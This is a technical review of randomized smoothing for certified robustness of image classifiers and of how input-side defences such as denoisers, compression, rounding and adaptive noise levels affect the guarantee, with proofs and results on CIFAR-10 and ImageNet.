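# Randomized smoothing combined with input-side defences: what can be certified and what the evidence shows

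## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction, and what input-side defences do

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one whose predictions are guaranteed not to change when the image is altered by less than a stated amount. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. Input-side defences alter the image before the classifier processes it, for instance by compressing or cleaning it, in the hope of destroying whatever an attacker has added. They usually provide no guarantee. Researchers combine the two methods to keep the guarantee and improve accuracy, but whether a given combination does so depends on the details of both.

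### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change to an image can be too small for a person to see. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), two groups independently discovered adversarial examples for deep neural networks in 2013, when they found that they could compute such changes by following the gradient of an objective that rewards a wrong answer.

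A digital image is a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1, with one for each colour value of each pixel. A perturbation is a second list that the attacker adds to the first. Its l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and its l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number. Standard attacks can use either norm to limit the perturbation. Projected gradient descent, for example, takes small steps towards a wrong answer and, after each step, brings the perturbation back within the permitted size.

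Most of the evidence on smoothing comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, each with 3,072 values. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually read its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. When an attacker shifts every value by the same amount, the l2 norm grows with the number of values, but the l-infinity norm doesn't. For a shift of 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the l-infinity norm is 8/255, or about 0.031, on both datasets, while the l2 norm is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on ImageNet.

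NIST reports that researchers have repeatedly published defences against such attacks after testing them on weak attackers, and that stronger attackers have then broken them. It lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as three families of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that smoothing reduces accuracy.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

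Start from any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the image x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Randomized smoothing adds independent noise to each pixel value. The noise has standard deviation σ, called the noise level, which is the same for every image.

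Earlier work by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues had already proved that g resists small perturbations, with bounds that understated how well. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the bound that the field now uses. Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and returns every other class with probability at most pB, where pA is at least pB. Then g returns A for every perturbation of x whose l2 norm is below

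R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.90 becomes 1.28. If only pA is known, the other classes have a combined probability of at most 1 − pA, so the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.25, if the classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies to class A, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. At 99% it is 0.58, and at 60% only 0.06. Bounding the runner-up separately, with pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.05, raises the radius from 0.32 to 0.37. These radii are much smaller than the noise, which has an l2 norm of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 97 on an ImageNet image. Cohen and colleagues suggest picturing the large random disturbance as drowning out the small malicious one.

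The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with what is known about f, which is only that it returns A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. These copies form a bell-shaped cloud around x. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The worst classifier is the one that returns A least often on this second cloud.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 on the best way to tell two distributions apart, settles this. The ratio of the second cloud's density to the first depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. A classifier therefore does the most damage if all its wrong answers lie at the far end, where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. The worst case is a linear classifier, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, class A on the near side and another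 class beyond it. On the shifted cloud it returns A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example with σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.90, this probability is 0.90 with no perturbation, 0.74 at a perturbation of size 0.16, and one half at 0.32. Up to that point, A keeps its majority even in the worst case, so g's prediction cannot change. When there is a separate bound pB, the same argument limits the runner-up's probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the perturbation size at which the two expressions are equal. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates the result as lower and upper bounds on a class's probability at any nearby image. These bounds depend only on the probability at the original image, the noise level and the distance, and not separately on the model's architecture or the content of the image.

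The linear classifier also shows that certifying a radius larger than R requires knowing more about f than how often it returns each class. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier that fits the known probabilities but whose smoothed version changes its prediction under that perturbation.

The certificate relies only on the class probabilities, so a particular network may withstand larger perturbations than it guarantees. For a two-class linear classifier, R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same class everywhere, so the true radius is infinite, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Real networks lie between these extremes. When the same researchers attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of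 projected gradient descent, they changed its answer on 17% of the certified images with perturbations of up to 1.5R, and on 53% with perturbations of up to 2R. A stronger attack might have changed more answers, so these are minimum figures. The true radius is therefore less than 2R for at least half of the certified images.

### From votes to a certificate

The theorem concerns exact probabilities, and for a neural network nobody can compute them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out, experimenters have to estimate them from random samples and apply confidence bounds before they report a radius. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

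1. Draw a few noisy copies of the image, typically 100, run each through the base classifier, and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. Compute from that count a lower confidence bound on pA which is too high with probability at most α, typically 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

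The two batches of noise must be separate. If the same batch were used to choose the class and to estimate its probability, the class would win partly by luck, and the same lucky votes would make the bound too high. Choosing the wrong class in the first step does little harm, because that class will rarely win more than half of the second batch, and without a majority the procedure abstains. The third step uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is roughly the smallest value of pA that gives a count at least this high a probability above α. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.897, and at σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.316 instead of the 0.320 that pA = 0.9 would give. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 0.28.

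The guarantee is probabilistic only because an unlucky draw of noise may lead the procedure to overestimate pA and certify too large a radius. α limits the chance of this. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the robust radius is at least r. Someone who certifies the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001 should expect at most ten false certificates. A correct certificate covers every perturbation inside the radius, even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the whole procedure and chooses the most harmful one. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on predicting certified radii with a less computationally demanding model, contrasts this guarantee with empirical defences, which remain open to attacks designed against them.

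A certificate also helps when the image has already been attacked. If the received image has certified radius R and the original lies within R of it, then g gives both the same class, though that class may be wrong.

In use, a system estimates g from far fewer votes than certification does. Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies each in 0.15 seconds, whereas a full certification took 110 seconds. A statistical test made the system abstain when the leading class was not clearly ahead, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a changed answer, up to the probability α, but an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to even, and the system will then often abstain.

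Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Imagine the easiest possible case, a base classifier that returns A on every input, so that the true radius is infinite. All n votes agree, and the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), which is high but below 1. The radius is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, the maximum any image can receive. This maximum grows slowly with the number of votes, from 2.46σ with 1,000 votes to 4.35σ with a million. Cohen and colleagues write that 4σ needs roughly 100,000 samples, but that figure is rounded, and their formula gives about 218,000. The choice of α matters even less. Making α a thousand times smaller while keeping 100,000 votes lowers the maximum only to 3.64σ.

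Because of this ceiling, published plots of accuracy against radius slope gently and then drop abruptly to zero. Voráček traces the drop to the Clopper-Pearson bound, which can never exclude values of pA above α^(1/n), whatever the votes, and is therefore more cautious than necessary for those values. He derives a randomized version of the bound that keeps the same failure probability and makes the drop less abrupt.

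### What smoothing achieved on ImageNet in 2019

The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier. The table gives the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues for three noise levels, with a ResNet-50 base classifier, 100,000 votes per image and α = 0.001.

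| Noise level σ | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, from a classifier with 67% standard accuracy. At radius 1.0 it was 37%, with 57% standard accuracy. The 19% at radius 2.0 and the 12% at radius 3.0 came from the noisiest classifier, which was right on 44% of unaltered images. A misprint in the summary at the front of the paper pairs the 19% with σ = 0.50 and a standard accuracy of 57%. The sampling ceiling at σ = 0.50 is 1.91, so no image could be certified at radius 2.0. The top row has zeros for the same reason, since the ceiling at σ = 0.25 is 0.95.

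These radii are visually small. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The 49% has a standard error of about two percentage points because the researchers certified only 500 ImageNet images. The chance of false certificates adds less uncertainty, since the paper's correction for it would lower the 49% to about 48%, at 99% confidence. In 2019 no other certified defence worked on ImageNet at full resolution. The results are now used mainly as a baseline for later methods.

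The table also shows a trade-off common to all smoothing methods. The radius grows in proportion to σ if the vote shares stay the same, but heavier noise removes the information that distinguishes the classes, so the votes spread across them. Certified accuracy declines more steeply on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of images there at radius 0.5, using σ = 0.50 and with a standard accuracy of 66%, but no noise level certified more than 22% at radius 1.0. Resolution explains part of the gap. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise and keeps most of the picture, so a large image can tolerate more noise than a small one before its content is lost.

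### Kinds of input-side defence

An input-side defence changes the image before the classifier reads it. The simplest are fixed transformations, which apply the same operation and settings to every image. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested several on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They reduced the colour depth to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values per colour and rounds away most small changes, though a value close to a rounding boundary can still change by a whole step. They compressed images as JPEG files at quality 75 out of 100. They also took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the classifier's predictions. Cropping and enlarging shift and rescale the perturbation without removing it, and many attacks depend on its exact position.

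Learned cleaning uses a model trained on clean images. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes one variant that uses a generator, a network that produces images from a short code. The defender searches for the code whose output is closest to the received image and passes that output to the classifier. A generator that produces only natural-looking images should be unable to reproduce the adversarial changes. Denoisers, which are networks trained to remove noise, are another variant and the most important one for smoothing.

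A third approach solves a new optimisation problem for each image. Total variation minimisation, in the version of Guo and colleagues, discards a random half of the pixel values and reconstructs the simplest image that agrees with the rest. If M marks the values kept, the defender seeks the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z)

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the weight λ was 0.03. Small scattered perturbations raise the total variation, so minimising it tends to remove them, along with some real texture. Image quilting, also from Guo's paper, rebuilds the picture from a library of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches taken from clean images, so that ideally none of the attacker's pixels remain. These groups overlap, since searching for a generator's code also requires an optimisation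 for each image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that total variation minimisation slows down every prediction and that quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

The remaining kind, preemptive robustification, is applied before an attack. The owner of an image alters it slightly before an adversary receives it, which makes it harder to attack. A photographer or a website operator could do this before publication. The defender works on the original image, so there is no attack to undo. The method is of no use for images that reach the defender only through the adversary.

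Guo and colleagues tested such defences alone. Four standard attacks fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image. With the transformations in place, the same network classified 40 to 60% of the attacked images correctly when it averaged over crops, and 30 to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Its accuracy on clean images was 76%. The gains are large, but the attacker knew the network's weights and did not know that a defence existed. The results are empirical robust accuracies, meaning accuracies on inputs from particular attacks, which can overstate true robustness but not understate it. The researchers expected their defences to resist better-informed attackers because the transformations are random and have no usable gradient. Attackers later developed a technique, listed by NIST, that substitutes an approximate gradient for the missing one.

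### Why researchers stack the two

The randomized smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is of little use unless that classifier is accurate under heavy noise. An ordinary network is not, because it is trained only on clean images, and images with even moderate noise look unlike anything in its training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a separate base classifier on noisy images for each noise level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) names this dependence on noise-aware training as one of smoothing's two main limitations. Because of it, a defender cannot simply smooth the best available classifier.

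A transformation that repairs each noisy copy could remove the need for special training. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes the best-known arrangement of this kind, denoised smoothing, in one line:

f(x + ε) = f_cls(denoise(x + ε))

Here the denoiser runs on every noisy copy before the classifier f_cls, and together they form one base classifier f. The theorem holds for any f, even one with random outputs, so the certified radius follows from the votes exactly as before. The denoiser makes the classifier more accurate under noise, and the robustness of the combined system no longer depends on particular attacks failing.

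## Proofs: which combinations keep the guarantee

A denoiser can clean every noisy copy, as in denoised smoothing, or clean the received image once, before the system adds noise. In both cases, the formula turns the vote counts into a radius around the image to which the system adds noise. In denoised smoothing, that is the received image, which is the one an adversary perturbs. If the denoiser runs first, it is the cleaned image, and a small change to the received image may cause a large change to the cleaned one.

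*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sound recordings, which software usually rescales and converts to a spectrogram before classification. It shows that two systems can report the same radius but guarantee different things.

### Transforming each noisy copy

Let t be the transformation and h an ordinary classifier. Together they form one base classifier, f(z) = h(t(z)), as in denoised smoothing, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to f unchanged. Only the vote shares differ, because they are now computed from the outputs of f rather than those of h alone.

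A later form of the theorem, which Cohen and colleagues credit to two other groups, shows why this holds even for a very irregular t. Let q(z) be the probability that f returns class A on the noisy copy z. It is 0 or 1 if f is deterministic and can lie in between if f is random. The vote share pA(x) is the average of q(x + ε) over the noise. The result is that the score

S_A(x) = σΦ⁻¹(pA(x))

changes by at most ‖δ‖ when the image moves by δ, and the proof needs only that q lies between 0 and 1. A perturbation can therefore lower the score of A by at most ‖δ‖ and raise the score of the runner-up B by at most ‖δ‖. Class A stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖ < S_A(x) − S_B(x), which is the certified radius again. Nothing in this argument requires t to be continuous or differentiable, or to give the same output twice. JPEG compression, rounding, random crops and a search through a generator's codes all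 keep the certificate, although the radius will be small if they make the classifier less accurate under noise.

The argument requires the same f at x and at x + δ. The transformation may therefore use the noisy copy, fresh random numbers and anything the defender fixed beforehand, such as network weights or a library of patches, but not the received image itself. Park and colleagues test a step that rescales each noisy recording to the loudness of the clean one, and they treat this step as part of the base classifier. But the loudness of the clean recording depends on x, so an adversary who alters x can alter the loudness too. Rescaling every copy to one constant loudness would remove the problem.

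Clipping is a common transformation that users may not notice. Noise pushes many pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, and some software cuts them back to the nearest limit. With σ = 0.5, a value of 0.9 ends up above 1 in 42% of the noisy copies. The certificate still holds, but it applies to the classifier with clipping included, which can be less accurate. When Park and colleagues clipped noisy recordings of spoken keywords, the share classified correctly with a positive certified radius fell from 92% to 80%. In that experiment, clipping changed the recordings about 270 times as much as the noise did.

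### Transforming the received image

If t acts before the noise, the system computes G(x) = g(t(x)), where g is the smoothed classifier. Certifying g at t(x) in the usual way gives a radius R, and g returns A at every point less than R away from t(x). But the adversary changes x, so a guarantee for x also requires a bound on how far t(x + δ) can be from t(x).

Suppose that t is L-Lipschitz, which means that the outputs for any two images lie at most L times as far apart as the images themselves. Then

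‖t(x + δ) − t(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

and the right-hand side is below R whenever ‖δ‖ < R/L. The certified radius at x is therefore R/L. Doubling the contrast of an image gives L = 2 and halves the radius. Enlarging an image threefold by repeating its pixels gives L = 3, because each change then appears nine times and its l2 norm triples.

L can also be below 1. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels gives L = 1/2, so a radius of 0.5 on the small image becomes 1.0 on the original. This does not add robustness. Averaging also halves the noise, so adding noise of level 2σ to the original before averaging would give an equally large certificate.

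Orthogonal projection is the clearest example of a transformation that is safe to apply before the noise. It keeps the part of an image that lies in a chosen subspace, such as the coarse detail, and discards the part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the kept part of a perturbation cannot be longer than the whole, so L = 1 and the radius carries over to x unchanged. A perturbation that lies entirely in the discarded part has no effect, whatever its size, so the guarantee extends further in those directions. Cropping to a fixed window and applying a fixed mask are special cases. For both, the order does not matter, because cropping a noisy image gives the same result as adding noise to the crop.

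Rounding behaves very differently. The eight levels of Guo and colleagues' 3-bit colour reduction are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with thresholds halfway between them. Take an image in which 100 values equal 0.071, just below the first threshold at 1/14, or about 0.0714. All of them round to 0. An adversary adds 0.001 to each, and all of them round to 1/7. The perturbation has an l2 norm of

√100 × 0.001 = 0.01

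and the rounded image moves by

√100 × 1/7 ≈ 1.43

which is 143 times as far. A certificate of radius 1.0 around the rounded image would not cover this attack, small as it is. If the values lay even closer to the threshold the factor would be larger still, so no finite L exists. An adversary who must submit an ordinary 8-bit file cannot make changes smaller than 1/255, but even then the factor is 36. Suitable values are not rare either. Of the 256 possible values in such a file, 14 lie next to a threshold, which would be about 170 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image if they were evenly spread.

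If the same rounding runs on each noisy copy, this attack has almost no effect. At σ = 0.25, the noise spreads each value over several levels, and a shift of 0.001 changes the probability that a value rounds to any one level by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Some transformations have no useful L but never move an image far. Suppose that t moves every image by at most d, and that g, without the transformation, has certified radius R at x itself. The transformed attacked image then satisfies

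‖t(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖t(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖δ‖ ≤ d + ‖δ‖

so G still returns A if ‖δ‖ < R − d. A defender who instead certifies around t(x), which is what the running system does by default, has to subtract d twice. The clean image may have moved by d in one direction and the attacked image by d in the other, which leaves R − 2d.

This bound is useless for rounding to eight levels. Each value can move by up to 1/14, so d is √3,072/14, or about 3.96, on CIFAR-10 and about 27.7 on ImageNet. Even at σ = 1, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify is 3.81, which is smaller than d on both datasets. Rounding to 256 levels reduces d to about 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. That loss matters only if the adversary can submit values between the levels, since this rounding doesn't change an 8-bit image.

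Learned cleaning before the noise usually has neither bound. A defender could try to compute L for a denoising network, but Cohen and colleagues note that global bounds on L tend to be very loose for expressive networks and that the exact local value is intractable. A search for the closest image that a generator can produce may jump between two distant candidates when the received image lies about halfway between them. Total variation minimisation is more promising, because the textbook version, which penalises the squared distance to all the pixels, has L = 1 if the defender solves it exactly. That result does not cover the version of Guo and colleagues, which drops random pixels and does not square the distance.

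Park and colleagues added noise either to recordings of environmental sounds or to their log-mel features, which are spectrograms on a logarithmic scale. With noise on the features, 68.4% of the recordings had a correct answer and a positive radius, compared with 65.5% with noise on the waveform. The higher figure applies to changes in the features, and nobody has bounded how far a small change to the waveform can move them, so it does not mean greater robustness to altered sound. Nearly silent passages are especially sensitive because the logarithm is steepest near zero.

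All these bounds concern transformations that run after the adversary has perturbed the image. If an owner alters an image before releasing it, the adversary perturbs the altered image, so a certificate around that image applies directly.

### Choices that depend on the received image

Many defences adapt to each image, for example by computing a mask that hides the background, shifting the noise towards a likely class, or choosing the noise level. The usual certificate assumes that this choice is the same for x and x + δ. But a running system that receives x + δ has no access to x, so it makes the choice from x + δ, and the adversary can influence it.

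A defence that uses a mask can often keep the guarantee by computing the mask separately from each noisy copy. The mask is then part of the base classifier, so the proof applies unchanged. The mask may be worse, however, because heavy noise makes the object harder to find.

Adding noise whose mean μ(x) depends on the image x is the same as first moving x to t(x) = x + μ(x) and then adding noise with mean zero. If the shift is never longer than d, the displacement bound applies. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) describes such a scheme for two classes, called locally biased smoothing. A helper guesses the class, for instance by copying the label of the nearest known example, and the scheme moves the image towards that class. An adversary who changes the helper's guess reverses the direction of the shift.

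The noise level is harder, because changing it does not move the image, and neither bound applies. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. The defender picks the noise level that makes the certified radius largest. At the point (50, 0), almost all the noisy copies land in class 0, and the radius keeps growing as the noise increases. It is about 77 at σ = 20, so the certificate covers the origin, and the system should return class 0 there too. But when the input is the origin, a search that starts at σ = 0.25 moves to lower noise, almost all the copies stay inside the circle, and the system returns class 1.

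The certificate at (50, 0) is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 20 everywhere, including at the origin, but the defender runs a different classifier.

Súkeník and colleagues judge the certificates of three earlier papers invalid because of this mistake. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, also search for the best noise level for each test image and then apply the constant-noise formula. On CIFAR-10 they report that this raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41% to 54%. They concede that deployment may require a consistent noise level but maintain that the certification is sound. Each certificate is sound if the noise level chosen for that image stays fixed, but their figures do not show what a single system would achieve if it repeated the search on every image it received.

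### How much the noise level may vary

Súkeník and colleagues then ask what can be certified if the noise level really does change from σ₀ at x₀ to σ₁ at a nearby point x₁. As in the standard proof, the worst-case base classifier gives its wrong answers where the second noise cloud is densest relative to the first. The logarithm of that density ratio at a point z is

‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²) + a constant

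If the two noise levels are equal, the squared terms in z cancel, which gives the flat boundary of the standard proof. If they differ, a squared term remains and the boundary is a sphere. The wrong answers fill the inside of the sphere when σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, and everything outside it when σ₁ is larger. The probability of a ball under Gaussian noise has no simple formula, but the non-central chi-squared distribution gives it numerically. The pair is certifiable if the wrong answers have a probability below one half at x₁.

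In high dimension this test fails even for tiny differences in noise level. The length of a Gaussian noise vector in N dimensions is close to σ√N, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. On CIFAR-10, noise of level 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, while noise of level 0.475 has a length of about 26.3, so the two ranges barely overlap. A base classifier that returns A if the noise is longer than 26.6 and B otherwise would return A on 99.9% of the copies at level 0.5, but B on about 80% of them at level 0.475, although the image is the same. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but we cannot rule it out from the vote share alone.

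Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a limit. If σ₁ is the smaller level, no certificate can connect the two points when

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − pA)/N))

They also prove a slightly tighter version. With pA = 0.999, it requires the lower noise level to be at least 95.3% of the higher one on CIFAR-10, and at least 99.4% on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. With pA = 0.9, the figures are 97.3% and 99.7%. These limits apply when the two points coincide, and the levels must be even closer when the points are apart. The noise levels that Kung and Chen found best on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.84 for cars and 0.36 for cats. This shows how much the noise level chosen by such a search can depend on the image, but it does not prove that any particular certificate is false, because cars and cats lie far apart.

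The repair is to force the noise level to change slowly. Súkeník and colleagues require that

|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ r‖x₀ − x₁‖

for some small rate r. At distance a from x₀, the noise level then lies between σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra). They prove that it is enough to check these two extremes, because any level in between is easier to certify. The certified radius is the largest distance up to which both extremes pass the test. It can never exceed the radius that constant noise would give for the same σ₀ and pA, so any benefit has to come from a better choice of σ₀.

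To certify a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 with pA = 0.999, r must be below 0.048, even under the generous limit above. The researchers used rates of 0.01 and 0.02, and set the noise level from the average distance between an image and its 20 nearest training images. That distance changes by at most as much as the image does, so the noise level cannot change faster than the chosen rate. At r = 0.01, it can change by about 1% over a distance of 1.

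The method certified somewhat more images than constant noise at noise levels 0.12 and 0.25, mostly by softening the abrupt drop at the sampling ceiling, but was generally worse at 0.50. Standard accuracy did not differ significantly. Numerical problems kept the researchers from running it on ImageNet. They estimate that the relative difference in noise level between two typical images has to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so higher resolution does not help. Slowly varying noise is therefore valid but can improve little on constant noise.

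### Other ways to make an adaptive choice safe

The simplest is to settle the choice before any image arrives. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove a certificate for noise that has a different standard deviation at each pixel, for example less in the centre of the image than at the edges. Dividing each pixel by its own noise level turns this into ordinary smoothing with σ = 1. If R is the radius on that scale, the guarantee covers every perturbation with

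√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < R

The largest l2 ball inside this region has radius R times the smallest σᵢ. Adding a fixed mean to the noise does not shrink the region, because the shift can be treated as part of the base classifier.

Hong and colleagues also let a network choose the noise for each image. They acknowledge the soundness problem and address it by using the noise settings chosen for the clean image on every perturbed version. Their theorem is correct under that condition, but a system that receives only the perturbed image cannot meet it.

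Some researchers have tried to meet it by giving the system a memory. The system reserves a ball around each image it has certified and gives the same answer to any later image inside that ball. Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers then depend on the order in which images arrive, which an attacker could exploit, and that two devices with separate memories can issue contradictory certificates. They add that such a memory would make almost any radius look valid on a small test set. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are so far apart that a defender could assign a radius of 4 or 5 to each without a collision.

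A sounder approach is to prove that the chosen noise level stays constant near x. Suppose it is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the classifier with that fixed level has certified radius R_c. The adaptive system is identical to the fixed one within R_σ, so its certified radius is min(R_σ, R_c). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* obtains R_σ by treating the choice between a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, as a classification problem and smoothing that classifier too. Either certificate may fail, and the failure probabilities add up. With 100,000 votes, splitting α = 0.001 evenly between the two certificates lowers a radius only from 2.290 to 2.288. The proofs have been formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

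The paper attributes its method's greater freedom to a proof that uses Lipschitz continuity instead of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The more important reason is that the method never certifies across a change of noise level. Where the level is constant, the Neyman-Pearson argument gives the same radius. The noise level may therefore jump by a factor of four between regions, but images close to a border get small certificates, which can lower certified accuracy. With the same ready-made denoiser and classifier, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 49% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 1.0, whereas the adaptive system certified 41% and 20%. However, the adaptive system still certified 3.5% at radius 2.0, which is larger than any radius that σ = 0.5 can certify.

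The defender can also use part of the noise budget to make the choice. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) computes a mask from one noisy copy of the input, then applies the mask to the input before adding noise to make a second copy. If the two copies have noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the certificate uses the σ that satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

You can check a proposed stack by finding each of its steps in the table below. R is the radius the standard formula gives when any adaptive choice is held fixed.

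| What the defence does | Example | Certified radius at the received image |
|---|---|---|
| Transforms each noisy copy without consulting the received image | Denoiser, JPEG, rounding, random crop | R |
| Transforms the received image, with a proven L | Projection (L = 1), doubled contrast (L = 2) | R/L, with R measured at t(x) |
| Transforms the received image and moves it by at most d | Rounding to 256 levels | R − d with R measured at x; R − 2d with R measured at t(x) |
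| Transforms the received image, with neither bound | Learned denoiser, generator search | None |
| Uses a different noise level for each pixel, settled in advance | Less noise in the centre | R times the smallest σᵢ, with R measured after rescaling to σ = 1 |
| Chooses the noise level from the received image, with proof that it is constant within R_σ | A second smoothed classifier makes the choice | min(R, R_σ); failure probabilities add |
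| Lets the noise level vary with a proven rate r | Distance to the nearest training images | At most R, computed numerically |
| Chooses a mask from a separate noisy copy | Two-step masking | Standard formula with the combined σ |
| Chooses anything from the received image without such a proof | Search for the best σ per image | None |

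## Certification experiments: denoising each noisy copy

Cleaning each noisy copy keeps the certificate valid, but the size of the certified radius depends on how accurately the classifier labels the denoised images, which only experiments can show. The first experiments, in 2020, gave smaller radii than training a network on noisy images. But in 2022, denoising with diffusion models raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 57% to 71%.

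### From cleaner copies to larger radii

Denoised smoothing passes each noisy copy through a denoiser before classifying it. The rest of the usual certification procedure, including the vote and the formula for the radius, stays the same.

The denoiser therefore affects the radius only through the vote share pA. In the earlier example at σ = 0.25, raising pA from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the radius from 0.32 to 0.58. Reaching a radius of 0.58 with pA still at 0.90 would require raising σ to 0.45, and the heavier noise would itself lower pA. The same nine-point gain from 0.60 to 0.69 lifts the radius only from 0.06 to 0.12. Large radii therefore come from images whose denoised copies the classifier almost never mislabels.

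The largest possible certified radius also depends on the number of votes. Most of the ImageNet experiments below used 10,000 votes instead of 100,000, which lowers this limit from 3.81σ to 3.20σ, or 1.60 at σ = 0.5.

Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of exactly known strength, whereas earlier input-side denoisers had to remove a perturbation that an adversary had designed to survive denoising. The adversary's perturbation may well pass through the denoiser, but the certificate already accounts for it.

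### Denoisers built for existing classifiers

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, set out to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier put a denoising network in front of a classifier, but they had then fine-tuned the classifier as well. Salman's group left the classifier alone and trained a separate denoiser D for each noise level. They compared two training losses. The mean squared error rewards the denoiser for restoring the original pixels:

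L_MSE = E ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²

The stability loss rewards it for preserving the classifier's answer:

L_stab = E CE(F(D(x + δ)), f(x))

Here δ is the smoothing noise, f(x) is the class the classifier predicts for the clean image, and F gives its probabilities for all classes. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when F gives f(x) a low probability. Neither loss needs true labels. Denoisers trained for stability left strange artefacts in the images but produced higher certified accuracy than denoisers trained only to restore pixels. Training for stability from scratch took too much computation on ImageNet, so the researchers trained with the squared error first and then fine-tuned for stability.

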